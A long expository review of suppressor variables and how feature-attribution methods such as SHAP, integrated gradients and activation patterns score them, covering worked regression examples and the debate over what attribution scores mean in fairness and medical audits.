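# Suppressor variables and misleading attributions in audits of what a model relies on

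## Suppressor variables, feature attribution and what an audit claims

A suppressor variable is an input to a statistical model that has little or no association with the predicted outcome but improves the prediction by canceling irrelevant variation in another input. Psychologists and statisticians described such variables around 1940, when one practical problem was how to combine test scores to select people for jobs. The subject has drawn new attention because auditors of machine-learning models now rely on software that scores every input for its importance, and much of that software gives suppressor variables high scores. An auditor may then report that a model depends on race or sex when the model uses it only to subtract out a difference between groups that is unrelated to the outcome. Researchers disagree about whether such a report is wrong.

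Reports usually treat an input's importance score as evidence of how much the model relies on that input. The review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* describes a neural network that put a 61-year-old woman's risk of heart disease at 12 per cent. She turned out to have microvascular coronary disease. The importance scores were −0.28 for female sex and −0.19 for atypical symptoms, and the review concludes that they revealed a demographic bias. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) reports a "heavy reliance on demographic features" in models of credit default because age, education and marital status each scored higher than any financial variable. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the general rule that a high score for a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which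 the law restricts decisions) suggests that the attribute significantly influences the decision.

"The model relies on sex" could mean that the output changes when someone changes only the entry for sex, which is called functional reliance below. It could also mean that the outcome is more common in one sex and the model has learnt this from its data, or that the model predicts less accurately without information about sex. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), an audit of medical image models, uses the last of these definitions, and then has to separate two possible causes of the lost accuracy. Age or sex may predict disease in the sample, or erasing age and sex may also remove some genuine disease signal. A reader who has never seen an importance score will probably take the phrase to mean that men and women with the same condition get different decisions.

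Often there is no need to choose between these meanings, because several hold at once. Hwang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, followed 96 people with unstable ankles for two years, trained models to predict a further sprain, and found sex among the inputs with the highest scores. In their data, 28 of the 49 men had sprained the ankle again, against 13 of the 47 women, so the obvious reading of the score is that it reflects this difference. If sex were a suppressor variable, the output would still change with the entry for sex and accuracy would still fall without it, but further sprains would be equally common in men and women.

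### Models, targets and scores

The models in these audits are supervised models, which are functions fitted to past examples. Each example pairs input features with a target, the recorded outcome. Fitting adjusts the function's parameters until its outputs come close to the recorded targets, in the hope that it will also do well on new cases. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die. Age and existing illnesses are features, and death is the target. Fitting aims for accuracy, regardless of how a feature contributes to it. A feature can help because it contains information about the target, or because it removes noise from another feature that does. Haufe and colleagues argue that people who interpret models tend to think only of the first kind of help, although the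 second is just as important to how a model with many features works.

A feature attribution method gives each feature a score for its importance. A global method gives each feature one score for the whole model, so age in the critical-care network gets a single number. A local method scores each feature separately for each case, so age may count heavily for one patient and hardly at all for the next. The −0.28 for the woman with heart disease is a local score. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the simplest global attribution is the list of weights.

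Many audits use Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory about sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are features. Start with no features known, so that the best prediction is the average outcome. Reveal the features one at a time and note how far the prediction moves at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average step over all the orders in which one could reveal them. With two features, A and B, there are only two orders, and the formula that Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use for the general case shrinks to this:

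```
value of A = ½ (E[Y | A] − E[Y]) + ½ (E[Y | A, B] − E[Y | B])
```

where E[Y | A] is the expected target once A is known. SHAP, the software that most audits run, approximates these values, and its versions differ in what they do about the features not yet revealed. Marginal SHAP fills them in independently of the known features; conditional SHAP fills them in according to their correlations with the known ones. The formula above is of the conditional kind. Its second half matters most for what follows, since a feature that is useless by itself can still move the prediction once another feature is known.

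### Horst's suppressors

*Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) traces the idea to Mendershausen, who wrote of "clearing variates" in 1939, and to the psychologist Paul Horst, who gave it its current name in 1941. Horst distinguished prediction variables, which correlate appreciably with the outcome, from suppression variables, which hardly correlate with the outcome but do correlate with the prediction variables. He reasoned that most prediction variables mix a component related to the outcome with one that is not. Adding a measurement that tracks only the unrelated component lets the regression "suppress the irrelevant components of the prediction variables". Horst expected the prediction variables to have positive weights and the suppressors negative ones.

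*The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables* (Kim, 2019) retells Horst's best-known illustration, which concerns pilots. Verbal ability had almost no correlation with how well a pilot navigated, but it did correlate with the pilot's score for technical ability, which predicted navigation. Adding verbal ability to the regression substantially improved the prediction, and its weight was negative. Presumably, good readers score somewhat higher on a technical test than their technical skill warrants, and the negative weight corrects for the excess.

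The arithmetic for two features is short enough to do by hand. Scale the target y and the features x1 and x2 so that each has mean zero and standard deviation one. Write r_y1 and r_y2 for their correlations with the target and r_12 for their correlation with each other. The least-squares weights, as Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, set them out, are then:

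```
b1 = (r_y1 − r_y2·r_12) / (1 − r_12²)
b2 = (r_y2 − r_y1·r_12) / (1 − r_12²)
```

Suppose r_y1 = 0.5, r_12 = 0.6 and r_y2 = 0. The weights are then b1 = 0.5/0.64 = 0.78 and b2 = −0.3/0.64 = −0.47, so x2 gets a nonzero weight even though it has no correlation with the target. By itself, x1 explains 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance in the target, and the two features together explain 0.39.

The extra 0.14 comes from using x2 to remove variation in x1 that is unrelated to the target. The prediction 0.78·x1 − 0.47·x2 can be written as 0.78·(x1 − 0.6·x2), where the bracket is x1 with everything predictable from x2 removed. Because x2 is uncorrelated with the target, this leaves the covariance with the target at 0.5 but reduces the predictor's variance from 1 to 0.64. The correlation with the target therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and 0.625² is 0.39.

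Shapley values still give x2 a nonzero score. If we apply the same averaging to explained variance instead of to a single prediction, x2 adds nothing when it comes first and 0.14 when it comes after x1, so its share is 0.07, against 0.32 for x1. A reader of the two scores would learn that x2 matters somewhat, but not that it matters only because it corrects x1.

Now let x2 have a positive correlation with the target, r_y2 = 0.2. Its weight is then b2 = (0.2 − 0.3)/0.64 = −0.16. Higher values of x2 go with higher values of the target in the data, but they lower the model's prediction. In the table, r_y1 = 0.5 and r_12 = 0.6 are fixed, and only r_y2 varies.

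| r_y2 | b1 | b2 | Variance explained | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.27 | redundancy |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | boundary case |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.27 | negative suppression |
| 0 | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.39 | classical suppression |
| −0.2 | 0.97 | −0.78 | 0.64 | reciprocal suppression |

In the row for 0.3, x2 is correlated with the target but gets zero weight, because x1 already supplies everything that x2 could. An uncorrelated feature can also get a large weight, so anyone who uses weights to judge which features are correlated with the target can err in either direction.

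### Competing definitions

The names in the last column took decades to settle, and they have not settled completely. Lubin pointed out in 1957 that a variable can act as a suppressor even with a positive correlation to the outcome, which is negative suppression. Darlington in 1968 made the negative weight itself the definition. Then in 1974 Conger moved the definition away from the suppressor's own weight. A suppressor, in a passage that Pandey and Elliott quote, is "not defined by its own regression weight but rather by its effects" on the other variables: it is whatever raises their weights. This covered Horst's case and Lubin's. It also brought in a third type, reciprocal suppression, in which each of two features raises the weight of the other. In the table's last row b1 climbs from 0.5 to 0.97 and b2 goes from −0.2 to −0.78. (Some authors describe the reciprocal type as two features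 that both correlate positively with the outcome and negatively with each other. That is the same situation with the scale of one feature turned round.)

Other authors call classical, negative and reciprocal suppression "traditional", "net" and "cooperative", and McFatter preferred "enhancer" to "suppressor". Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, reviewed the competing definitions and drew the boundaries differently. Nazifi and Fadishei (2022), in *Supsim*, explain that this scheme uses "enhancement" when two features together explain more variance than the sum of what each explains alone, and "suppression" only when a sign reverses without the variance explained reaching that total. Under this scheme, the row for r_y2 = 0.2 is suppression, since 0.27 is less than 0.25 + 0.04, while Horst's own case, which gave the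 phenomenon its name, is enhancement. Martin and Haufe remark that the older definitions partly contradict one another and that some make sense only for linear models.

The important cases for audits are the classical one and those close enough to it that the variable's correlation with the target is negligible. Such cases occur in practice. Pandey and Elliott cite a study by Walker of administrators' salaries at educational institutions, in which level of education had a correlation with salary of 0.010 at public institutions and 0.014 at private ones. Its regression weight was nonetheless significant and negative, and including it raised the explained variance from 0.26 to 0.28 at public institutions and from 0.22 to 0.36 at private ones.

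### A blood marker with two baselines

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical version with sex as the suppressor. A physiological marker, such as a substance in the blood, indicates a disease. The marker's normal level differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. With invented numbers, healthy women might average 10 units and healthy men 14, and the disease might add 5 units in either sex. A reading between 14 and 15 could then belong to a healthy man or a sick woman. A model that also has the patient's sex can resolve this ambiguity by subtracting 4 from every man's reading, so that healthy patients of both sexes average 10 and sick patients average 15.

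Wilming and colleagues warn that a clinician who sees the weight on sex may conclude that sex correlates with the disease or even helps to cause it. Neither is true in the example. An auditor concerned with discrimination could make a related mistake by removing sex to end the model's "reliance" on it. In this example, the model's average output is the same for men and women with the subtraction. A model fitted to the marker alone would on average rate men as sicker than women, because men's readings run higher.

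In the example, disease raises the marker, and sex raises or lowers it. A common effect of two variables, like the marker, is called a collider. The two causes of a collider can be unrelated overall, as sex and disease are here, but appear related when the collider is held fixed. Among patients with a reading of 14.5, the women are mostly sick and the men mostly healthy. A model with both features makes this comparison because it estimates the probability of disease given a patient's reading and sex.

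Martin and Haufe give an example of the same structure with Shapley values, in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, the glucose reading averages 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. The size of the breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. If the reading is 140 after a breakfast of 20 units, diabetes is the likely explanation, because a healthy person would average 93 and a diabetic 133. After a breakfast of 120 units, a healthy person would average 133 and a diabetic 173, so the breakfast explains the same reading well enough. The Shapley formula for two features averages breakfast's contribution over both orders. A heavy breakfast contributes nothing when it comes first and lowers the probability of diabetes when it comes after a high glucose reading. Its score is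 therefore half of that reduction, and someone who read the negative score naively would conclude that a heavy breakfast protects against diabetes.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, whereas a collider is a common effect. A confounder makes the variables appear related until one holds it fixed, while holding a collider fixed introduces a misleading association. Nickerson and Brown illustrate confounding with a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78 per cent of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83 per cent. Yet open surgery did better on both large stones (73 per cent against 69) and small ones (93 against 87). Large stones are harder to treat, and 263 of the 350 patients who had open surgery had them, compared with only 80 of the 350 who had the other procedure. Stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the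 result, so holding it fixed removes the misleading comparison.

Nickerson and Brown prove that a reversal like the kidney-stone one is negative suppression in a table of counts, so a confounder can produce the same pattern of weights as a collider. Which causal diagram applies depends on how the data came about. The blood-marker example requires the disease to affect the marker, but the outcome cannot affect a selection test score because the pilot takes the test before navigating anything. For classical suppression in such cases, Kim uses a hidden common cause of the test score and later performance, and the suppressor also affects the score, so the score is still a collider. An auditor who has only the model and its scores cannot tell these causal structures apart.

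### What the arithmetic does with a suppressor

In the classical case, the model does use the suppressor. In the blood-marker model, sex has a non-zero weight. Changing the entry for sex in one patient's record while keeping the reading the same moves the output by four units, and dropping the column and refitting the model lowers accuracy. However, sex is not linked to the disease. A "suppressor attribution", a neutral term for a non-zero score on a suppressor variable, thus correctly describes the model's calculation but can easily be misread as evidence that the variable is linked to the outcome.

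By contrast, a non-zero score on a feature that the model's function ignores does not describe any step in the model's calculation, even if it does reflect something about the data. Suppose a model computes its output from the blood marker alone. Changing the entry for sex then cannot affect the output, but a method that uses correlations among features, such as conditional SHAP, may still give sex a non-zero score because sex correlates with the marker.

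Researchers take three positions on what suppressor variables mean for an audit. Haufe and colleagues regard attribution to a suppressor as a failure of the method. They argue that attribution scores can serve their intended purposes only if a non-zero score indicates a statistical association with the target, which they call the statistical association property. Others hold that an attribution should describe the function the model computes, so a method is right to give a suppressor a non-zero score and wrong to give one to a feature the function ignores. The third position is that an audit should test how the model behaves when its inputs change and compare its decisions and errors across groups, rather than rely on attributions.

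## The view that scoring a feature unrelated to the outcome is an error

The case against suppressor attributions began in brain imaging. Researchers there train classifiers to distinguish between two mental states using many measurement channels, such as scalp electrodes. They often take a large weight on a channel to mean that the brain activity it records is related to the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this interpretation can be wrong even for the best possible classifier. In their simplest example, channel 1 records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the brain signal exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1, although channel 2 contains no brain signal. They warn that a surgeon who used such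 weights to decide where to cut could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

The channel unrelated to the condition can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and channel 2 a correlation of 0.04, which is sampling noise around a true value of zero. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. The same thing can happen across time periods. A classifier that detects the response to a stimulus by subtracting the activity just before it will put a large weight on that earlier activity, even though it contains no response to the stimulus.

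### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues separate two things that a reader of weights tends to run together. The filter is the weight vector that best reads a signal out of the data. The pattern is the direction in which the data move when the signal changes. For a linear model with a single output f(x), the pattern is, up to scale, the covariance of each feature with that output:

```
pattern_j ∝ Cov(x_j, f(x))
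```

In the heartbeat example, the filter is (1, −1) and f(x) is the brain signal. Channel 1 varies with that signal and channel 2 does not, so the pattern is (1, 0). The filter and the pattern are proportional only when the features are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of brain recordings.

The filter (the model's weights) does not by itself determine the pattern (how strongly the signal appears in each channel). Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* that the irrelevant variation, which they call the distractor, largely fixes the direction of the weights. Suppose channel 1 is 2y + d and channel 2 is y + d, where y is the signal and d the distractor. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 gives y, so the weights are 1 and −1. The weights are the same if channel 1 is y + d and channel 2 is d. Channel 2 contains the signal only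 in the first case, so someone who has only the weights cannot tell whether it contains the signal.

A model with few non-zero weights, which many people hope will be easier to read, may still need to keep the suppressor because dropping it would reduce accuracy. To test whether such weights are easier to read, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in which they knew where the signal was, and compared each set of weights with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for ordinary weights and 0.65 for weights fitted with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. For the estimated patterns, it was between 0.96 and 0.99.

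They also found a large difference between patterns and filters in real data with no planted suppressor. From an EEG recording of a person resting with closed eyes, they extracted five components of the brain's alpha rhythm. A single brain source accounted almost perfectly for each pattern (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but poorly for the filters (0.27 to 0.56). All the filters had their largest weights over the center of the head, even for rhythms that came from the back. Kindermans and colleagues found something similar in VGG16, an image-recognition network. Neuron by neuron, a direction learnt from the data captured more of the information in the neuron's input than the weight vector did. They conclude that the network is largely in the regime where weights serve to cancel distractors.

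### The statistical association property

Wilming and colleagues, in the paper with the blood-marker example, turned this complaint about weights into a requirement for attribution methods in general. A feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. They offered this as a minimum condition, since they thought a full definition of importance was still out of reach. Haufe and colleagues, in the April 2026 version of *Explainable AI needs formalization*, state it as the statistical association property, with an allowance for sampling error:

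```
x_j gets a non-zero score  ⇒  x_j and y are not independent
```

The property requires only that a feature given nonzero importance be associated with the outcome. A method may still give zero to an informative feature, as it should if the model ignores that feature, and a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy the property trivially. The property is deliberately based on the association between x_j and y, which depends on the data and not on the model. Haufe and colleagues hold that nobody can interpret a model's behavior without knowing how the variables in its training data are related, and that most attribution methods ignore this.

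Their argument for the property starts from what people want attributions for, such as debugging. They describe a radiologist who trusts a cancer diagnosis when the highlighted tissue also looks cancerous to the radiologist, and dismisses the model when the highlights fall on features known to be unrelated to cancer. If those features are suppressors, the radiologist has rejected the model for using information that improves its predictions. The designers of LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, gave a similar example in which a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu and "no fatigue" counted against it, and can then judge whether to trust the diagnosis. Wilming and colleagues object that the doctor cannot judge this from the explanation, because LIME also highlights suppressors.

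Debugging can also mean looking for features that will cause errors later. A watermark that appears mostly on images of one class is a confounder, because the model can exploit it and will then do badly on images without it. But Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, note that a watermark unrelated to the class could also get a high score, because a model may subtract it from the pixels it covers. The developer should want to stop the model from exploiting the first watermark, but stopping it from subtracting the second would make its predictions worse.

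Researchers also use attributions for scientific discovery, to pick out genes or brain regions that may be linked to a disease. For this purpose, a high score on a suppressor is a false positive. The suppressor has the same role in the model every time someone fits it, so it keeps getting a high score, and the repeated result may convince people that it contains information about the disease.

People also use attributions to choose interventions. A bank customer may learn that a higher salary would have changed a loan decision, and an intensive-care team may look for a drug that lowers the predicted risk of death. Changing a suppressor can change the prediction but not the outcome. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to act on such advice when the aim is to change the outcome.

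They conclude that anyone who uses attributions for these purposes is in effect assuming the statistical association property. For discovery this seems right, since a claim to have found a disease gene is a claim of association. For interventions the property removes only some of the bad candidates. A symptom is associated with its disease, and treating it may do nothing for the disease, so Haufe and colleagues describe the property as necessary but not sufficient. (Strictly it is not quite necessary either. A cause can show no association with its effect if two influences cancel, which Wilming and colleagues consider irrelevant in practice, or if it matters only in combination with another feature.)

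The argument is weakest for debugging, because debugging covers several different questions. Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer may only want to know which features the model uses, in order to drop the rest. The model uses a suppressor, so a method that scored it zero would lead the developer to delete it and lose accuracy. Their objection is therefore narrower than the word "error" suggests, because they consider the score wrong only as evidence about the outcome, which is how they think most readers take it.

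### Two features with Gaussian noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what many common methods do in an example small enough to solve exactly. The target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. There are two features:

```
x1 = z + n1
x2 = n2
```

The noise terms n1 and n2 are Gaussian with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. Only x1 contains information about the target, and x2 is pure noise, independent of z.

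The best classifier follows from asking how much of n1 one can predict from x2. For Gaussian variables the answer is k·x2, with k = c·s1/s2. Subtracting it gives

```
x1 − k·x2 = z + (n1 − k·n2)
```

The noise left in the bracket has variance s1²(1 − c²), smaller than the original s1², and is independent of x2, so x2 can contribute nothing more. The best weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to −k. Scaling them so that their squares add up to one, which does not affect any decision, gives

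```
w1 = α,   w2 = −α·c·s1/s2,   where α = 1/√(1 + k²)
```

When s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, k is 1.01 and the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The feature that is useless by itself has a slightly larger weight, in absolute value, than the informative one. This weight is justified because using the feature reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29 and raises the share of correct classifications from 87 to 97 per cent. When c = −0.8, s1² = 1 and s2² = 0.15, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of x1, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove it.

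For the case x = (1, 0.5), the model's output is 0.70·1 − 0.71·0.5 = 0.35. The table gives both features' scores under the values used above. For methods that score single cases, it gives the scores for this case.

| Method | What the score measures | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the weights) | change in output per unit of this feature alone | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Marginal SHAP | Shapley value, other feature filled in independently | 0.70 | −0.36 |
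| Integrated gradients | gradient added up along a path from the baseline (0, 0) | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Conditional SHAP | Shapley value, other feature filled in from correlations | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Permutation importance | rise in squared error after shuffling this feature | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | rise in squared error after setting this weight to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern | covariance of this feature with the output | 0.91 | 0 |
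| M-plot | average output among cases with this feature value | 0.63 | 0 |
| FIRM | standard deviation of the M-plot average over all cases | 0.68 | 0 |

Two of these rows differ from the formulas in Wilming and colleagues' paper. The paper gives squared terms for integrated gradients, but the gradient of a linear model is constant, so the score is w_j(x_j − baseline_j). Its pattern score for x1 omits the variance of z. With the full covariance, that score is α(1 + s1²(1 − c²)), or 0.91. Neither slip affects which methods give x2 a score.

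Methods outside the table behave similarly. LIME approximates the model with a linear one, and this model is already linear, so LIME reproduces its weights up to scale. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs, amounts in a linear model to multiplying each input by its weight. Kindermans and colleagues observe that the distractor's contributions cancel when the model adds up its inputs but remain visible when listed one by one. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input with a different decision. In the case above, that means lowering x1 by 0.24 and raising x2 by 0.25, although changing x2 would not affect z.

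The last three methods give x2 exactly zero because they use the values of x1 that actually occur with x2. Among cases with x2 = 0.5, the average of x1 is 0.8·(0.89/0.71)·0.5, or about 0.51, so the average output is 0.70·0.51 − 0.71·0.5 = 0. For any value of x2, the noise it subtracts equals, on average, the noise in x1. Marginal SHAP sets x2 to 0.5 but fills in x1 from all cases, where its average is zero, so nothing offsets x2's contribution of −0.36.

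Wilming and colleagues say some methods give x2 a score of zero because they use the correlations in the data. That cannot be the whole reason, since conditional SHAP also uses the correlations and gives x2 a score of −0.14. When x2 is added before x1, its contribution in conditional SHAP is zero, as in the M-plot. When x2 is added after x1, it lowers the expected output from 0.63 to 0.35, because the suppressor is associated with the target once x1 is held fixed. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so x2's score is half of that drop. The methods that give zero use the correlations but also score each feature without holding any other fixed.

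Even within one family of Shapley values, a suppressor may or may not receive a nonzero score, depending on the version used. Dividing explained variance among the features using refitted models, as in the arithmetic for Horst's suppressors, gives x2 a score of 0.11. A version that takes less computation uses only the full model and multiplies each feature's weight by its correlation with the target. It gives x2 a score of zero because x2 has no correlation with the target. If an audit reports "Shapley values" without specifying which kind, readers can't tell whether a suppressor could appear among them.

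The statistical association property conflicts with other requirements for attributions, such as the sensitivity axiom proposed by the designers of integrated gradients. Under this axiom, if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The model outputs 0.35 for the input (1, 0.5) and 0.70 for the baseline (1, 0), which differ only in x2. Sensitivity therefore requires a non-zero score for x2, which the statistical association property forbids, so no method can satisfy both. Haufe and colleagues call axioms of this kind meaningful sanity checks, but deny that they establish whether an explanation is correct.

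### Why deletion tests do not settle it

Developers of attribution methods usually defend them with tests of faithfulness, based on the premise that deleting or scrambling an important feature should make the model's predictions worse. Pixel flipping removes parts of an image in order of their scores and measures how much the predictions worsen. Permutation importance, which is itself an attribution method, shuffles one feature's values across cases.

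A suppressor passes such tests. In the Gaussian example, setting the weight of x2 to zero raises the error rate from 3 to 13 per cent, so the test favors a method that gives x2 a high score over one that gives it zero. Haufe and colleagues conclude that neither the tests nor the methods properly account for how the features depend on one another. If so, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right about which features are related to the outcome.

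One problem with deleting a feature is that it creates cases that do not occur. Shuffling sex in the blood-marker data attaches men's readings to records marked female, so the model corrects a man's reading using a woman's baseline. Wilming and colleagues, who introduced that example, argue that feeding a model such records reveals little about its intended use. The remove-and-retrain variant avoids this problem by fitting a new model without the feature. But it does not help with suppressors, because the new model really is less accurate. In the Gaussian example, explained variance falls from 0.78 to 0.56.

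The tests are still right about accuracy. The model predicts worse without x2, which is the relevant fact for someone deciding whether to stop collecting x2. The criticism applies when a developer offers a drop in accuracy as proof that a feature is informative about the target.

### Protected attributes

Haufe and colleagues apply the argument to hiring, where a regulator might find that a model puts a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using information the attribute contains about the target, such as work performance as the employer recorded it. Or the attribute may track something irrelevant to performance, which the model removes from its output, "effectively to make the model invariant to that attribute". The regulator cannot tell which from the weight alone. In the blood-marker model, for instance, the weight on sex removes an irrelevant difference,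 so the average output is the same for men and women.

An even simpler example shows what Haufe and colleagues mean by invariance. Let x1 = y − x2, with x2 independent of the target y. The best model adds the two features and recovers y exactly. If x2 rises by one in the world, x1 falls by one and the output stays the same, but raising only the recorded value of x2 by one raises the output by one. Haufe and colleagues think examples like this call into question the notion of a model "using" a feature or basing its decision on it. The model functionally relies on x2, because functional reliance concerns changes to the recorded value, even though its output is independent of x2 across real cases.

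The benign reading holds only if the model's correction is the right size. In the blood marker example, the right correction for men is to subtract 4 units. If a badly fitted model subtracts 6, sick men come out 2 units lower than sick women, and the model will miss more of them. Sex is still unrelated to the disease, so a method with the statistical association property must still give sex a score of zero. An auditor who trusted that method would not see that the model treats the sexes differently for no good reason.

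The pattern would reveal this fault because it measures covariance with the model's output, which now varies with sex. But this would violate the property, which refers to the target. A feature can be related to the output but not to the target only when the model is imperfect, and Haufe and colleagues claim the property for pattern methods only under defined conditions. The brain-imaging paper already contained a related caution that if the model leaves noise in its output, channels containing only noise will also have nonzero pattern values, so one should check the model's accuracy before interpreting the pattern. For an audit of discrimination, a nonzero score in such a case is probably more useful than a score of zero.

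### Suppressors that are almost independent

The clear verdicts in these examples depend on x2 being exactly independent of the target, which real features rarely are. In the study of administrators' salaries, level of education had a correlation of 0.010 or 0.014 with salary, which is close to zero but may not be zero. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of the Gaussian example that if x2 contains a small portion of the signal, its correct importance is no longer clear.

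To see how much hangs on this, let x2 = ε·z + n2, with everything else as before. The best weights are now in the ratio

```
w1 : w2 = (s2² − ε·c·s1·s2) : (ε·s1² − c·s1·s2)
```

With ε = 0.01, x2 has a correlation of 0.014 with the target, the same as education has at the private institutions. The weights are still 0.70 and −0.71 to two decimal places, so the model has barely changed and uses x2 as it did before. But the statistical association property no longer applies to x2, so x2 can now receive a score of any size without violating it.

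In practice an auditor would have to test for the association, and the result would depend on the amount of data. A standard test will usually miss a correlation of 0.014 in 1,000 records and almost always detect it in 100,000. Wilming and colleagues suggested in their earlier paper that one might keep only features that are associated with the target and also score highly under a conventional method. This rule would remove x2 from the smaller audit's report but leave it in the larger audit's report with a score of −0.71.

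The pattern handles such cases better than the property does. For the best classifier in this example, the pattern is proportional to (1, ε), so x2 gets one hundredth of the score of x1 when ε is 0.01, and its score grows smoothly as the association grows. Advocates of the property can therefore give near-suppressors a sensible score, at least in linear models. But that score comes from the pattern, and the property would also allow a method that scored x2 above x1. Calling an attribution to a near-suppressor an error requires a standard beyond the property for how large a score a weak association should get.

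How often the problem arises is also uncertain. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely in real data, and they give plausible examples. Age can be a suppressor when a disease depends on blood pressure, because baseline blood pressure rises with age, and lighting and weather can be suppressors in photographs. Wilming and colleagues had earlier been more cautious, saying that the effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a good deal between fields. They recommend that anyone who plans to rely on attributions first run a simulation that uses realistic data from their field and has known informative features.

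## The view that attribution should describe the model's function

The rival view is that an attribution should describe what the model does with its inputs. An auditor who wants to know whether sex is associated with a disease can compute the association from patients' records without the model, but those records cannot show whether the model uses sex. If changing an input changes the output, the model uses that input, even if the input is a suppressor, and a score of zero would misdescribe the model.

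Most of the papers supporting this view predate the statistical association property. They dispute the SHAP designers' proposal to fill in missing features according to their correlations, but their arguments also apply to suppressors.

### Replacing one input at random

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, imagine a moving company that uses a model to decide whom to hire. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate with each other and with the decisions. It matters legally which of the two the model uses, because an employer in the United States may be able to defend the use of lifting ability as a business necessity. Correlations cannot show this, so an analyst replaces every woman's entry for gender with a random one, and the number of women approved stays the same. Doing the same with lifting ability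 raises the hiring of women by 20 per cent. The analyst concludes that, for this model, lifting ability influences whether women are hired more than gender does.

The general definition is

```
influence of input i = Q(real inputs) − Q(inputs with i replaced at random)
```

The replacement value comes from the input's own distribution, independently of the other inputs, which breaks the input's correlations with them. Q is the quantity the auditor cares about, such as the decision for one person or the gap in approval rates between two groups.

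Datta and colleagues trained models to predict high incomes from census data, with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression, the correlation between gender and the model's output was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it, so correlation alone could hardly distinguish the two models. But the influence of gender fell from 0.036 to exactly zero. In a second dataset, on arrests, the correlation fell from 0.265 to 0.253 and the influence from 0.135 to zero.

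With a suitable Q, this approach can show what a suppressor does. In the blood-marker model, which subtracts 4 units from every man's reading, let Q be the average output for men minus the average output for women. With the real entries, this gap is zero. If half of all patients are men and the entries for sex are randomized, the model subtracts an average of 2 units from both groups, so the average output is 4 units higher for men. The influence of sex on the gap is therefore 0 − 4 = −4, so the model's use of sex removes a gap of 4 units. Haufe and colleagues argue that a regulator cannot identify this benign role from a weight. Datta and colleagues found a similar effect in a model that predicts arrests. A history of drug use correlates with race, but using it made the predictions differ less between racial groups.

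### The person and the entry in the computer

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, put the view in causal terms. They distinguish a true feature, which is a property of a person or object, from the input, which is the number that the algorithm receives. Normally the two are equal, but an auditor can change the input and leave the person as they are. The inputs cause the output simply because that is how the software works, and this is all the causal knowledge that the test requires. Nobody has to know whether the disease affects the marker or the marker the disease. If the auditor sets a group S of inputs to fixed values, the expected output is

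```
E[output | do(x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
```

where "do" marks an intervention. The average on the right runs over the other inputs as they occur in the whole dataset, and not only in cases that share the values x_S. Marginal SHAP fills in missing features in just this way. The designers of SHAP had treated it as a convenient approximation to conditional SHAP. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the ideal was wrong.

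Their distinction also explains much of the puzzle in Haufe and colleagues' example, where x1 = y − x2 and the model adds x1 and x2. A rise in the true x2 changes both inputs, while an edit to the x2 entry changes only one, so a model can respond to the edit and not to the rise without contradiction. The two camps still disagree about which intervention should matter to an auditor.

The experiments in the paper add little to this argument. Janzing and colleagues generated random linear models and defined each feature's true contribution as its weight times its difference from the average. Marginal SHAP came closer to these values than conditional SHAP did. But for a linear model, marginal SHAP equals that product, apart from sampling error, so anyone who prefers conditional SHAP would reject that definition of true contribution.

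### The dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state the requirement as an axiom. A feature is a dummy if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for every such feature:

```
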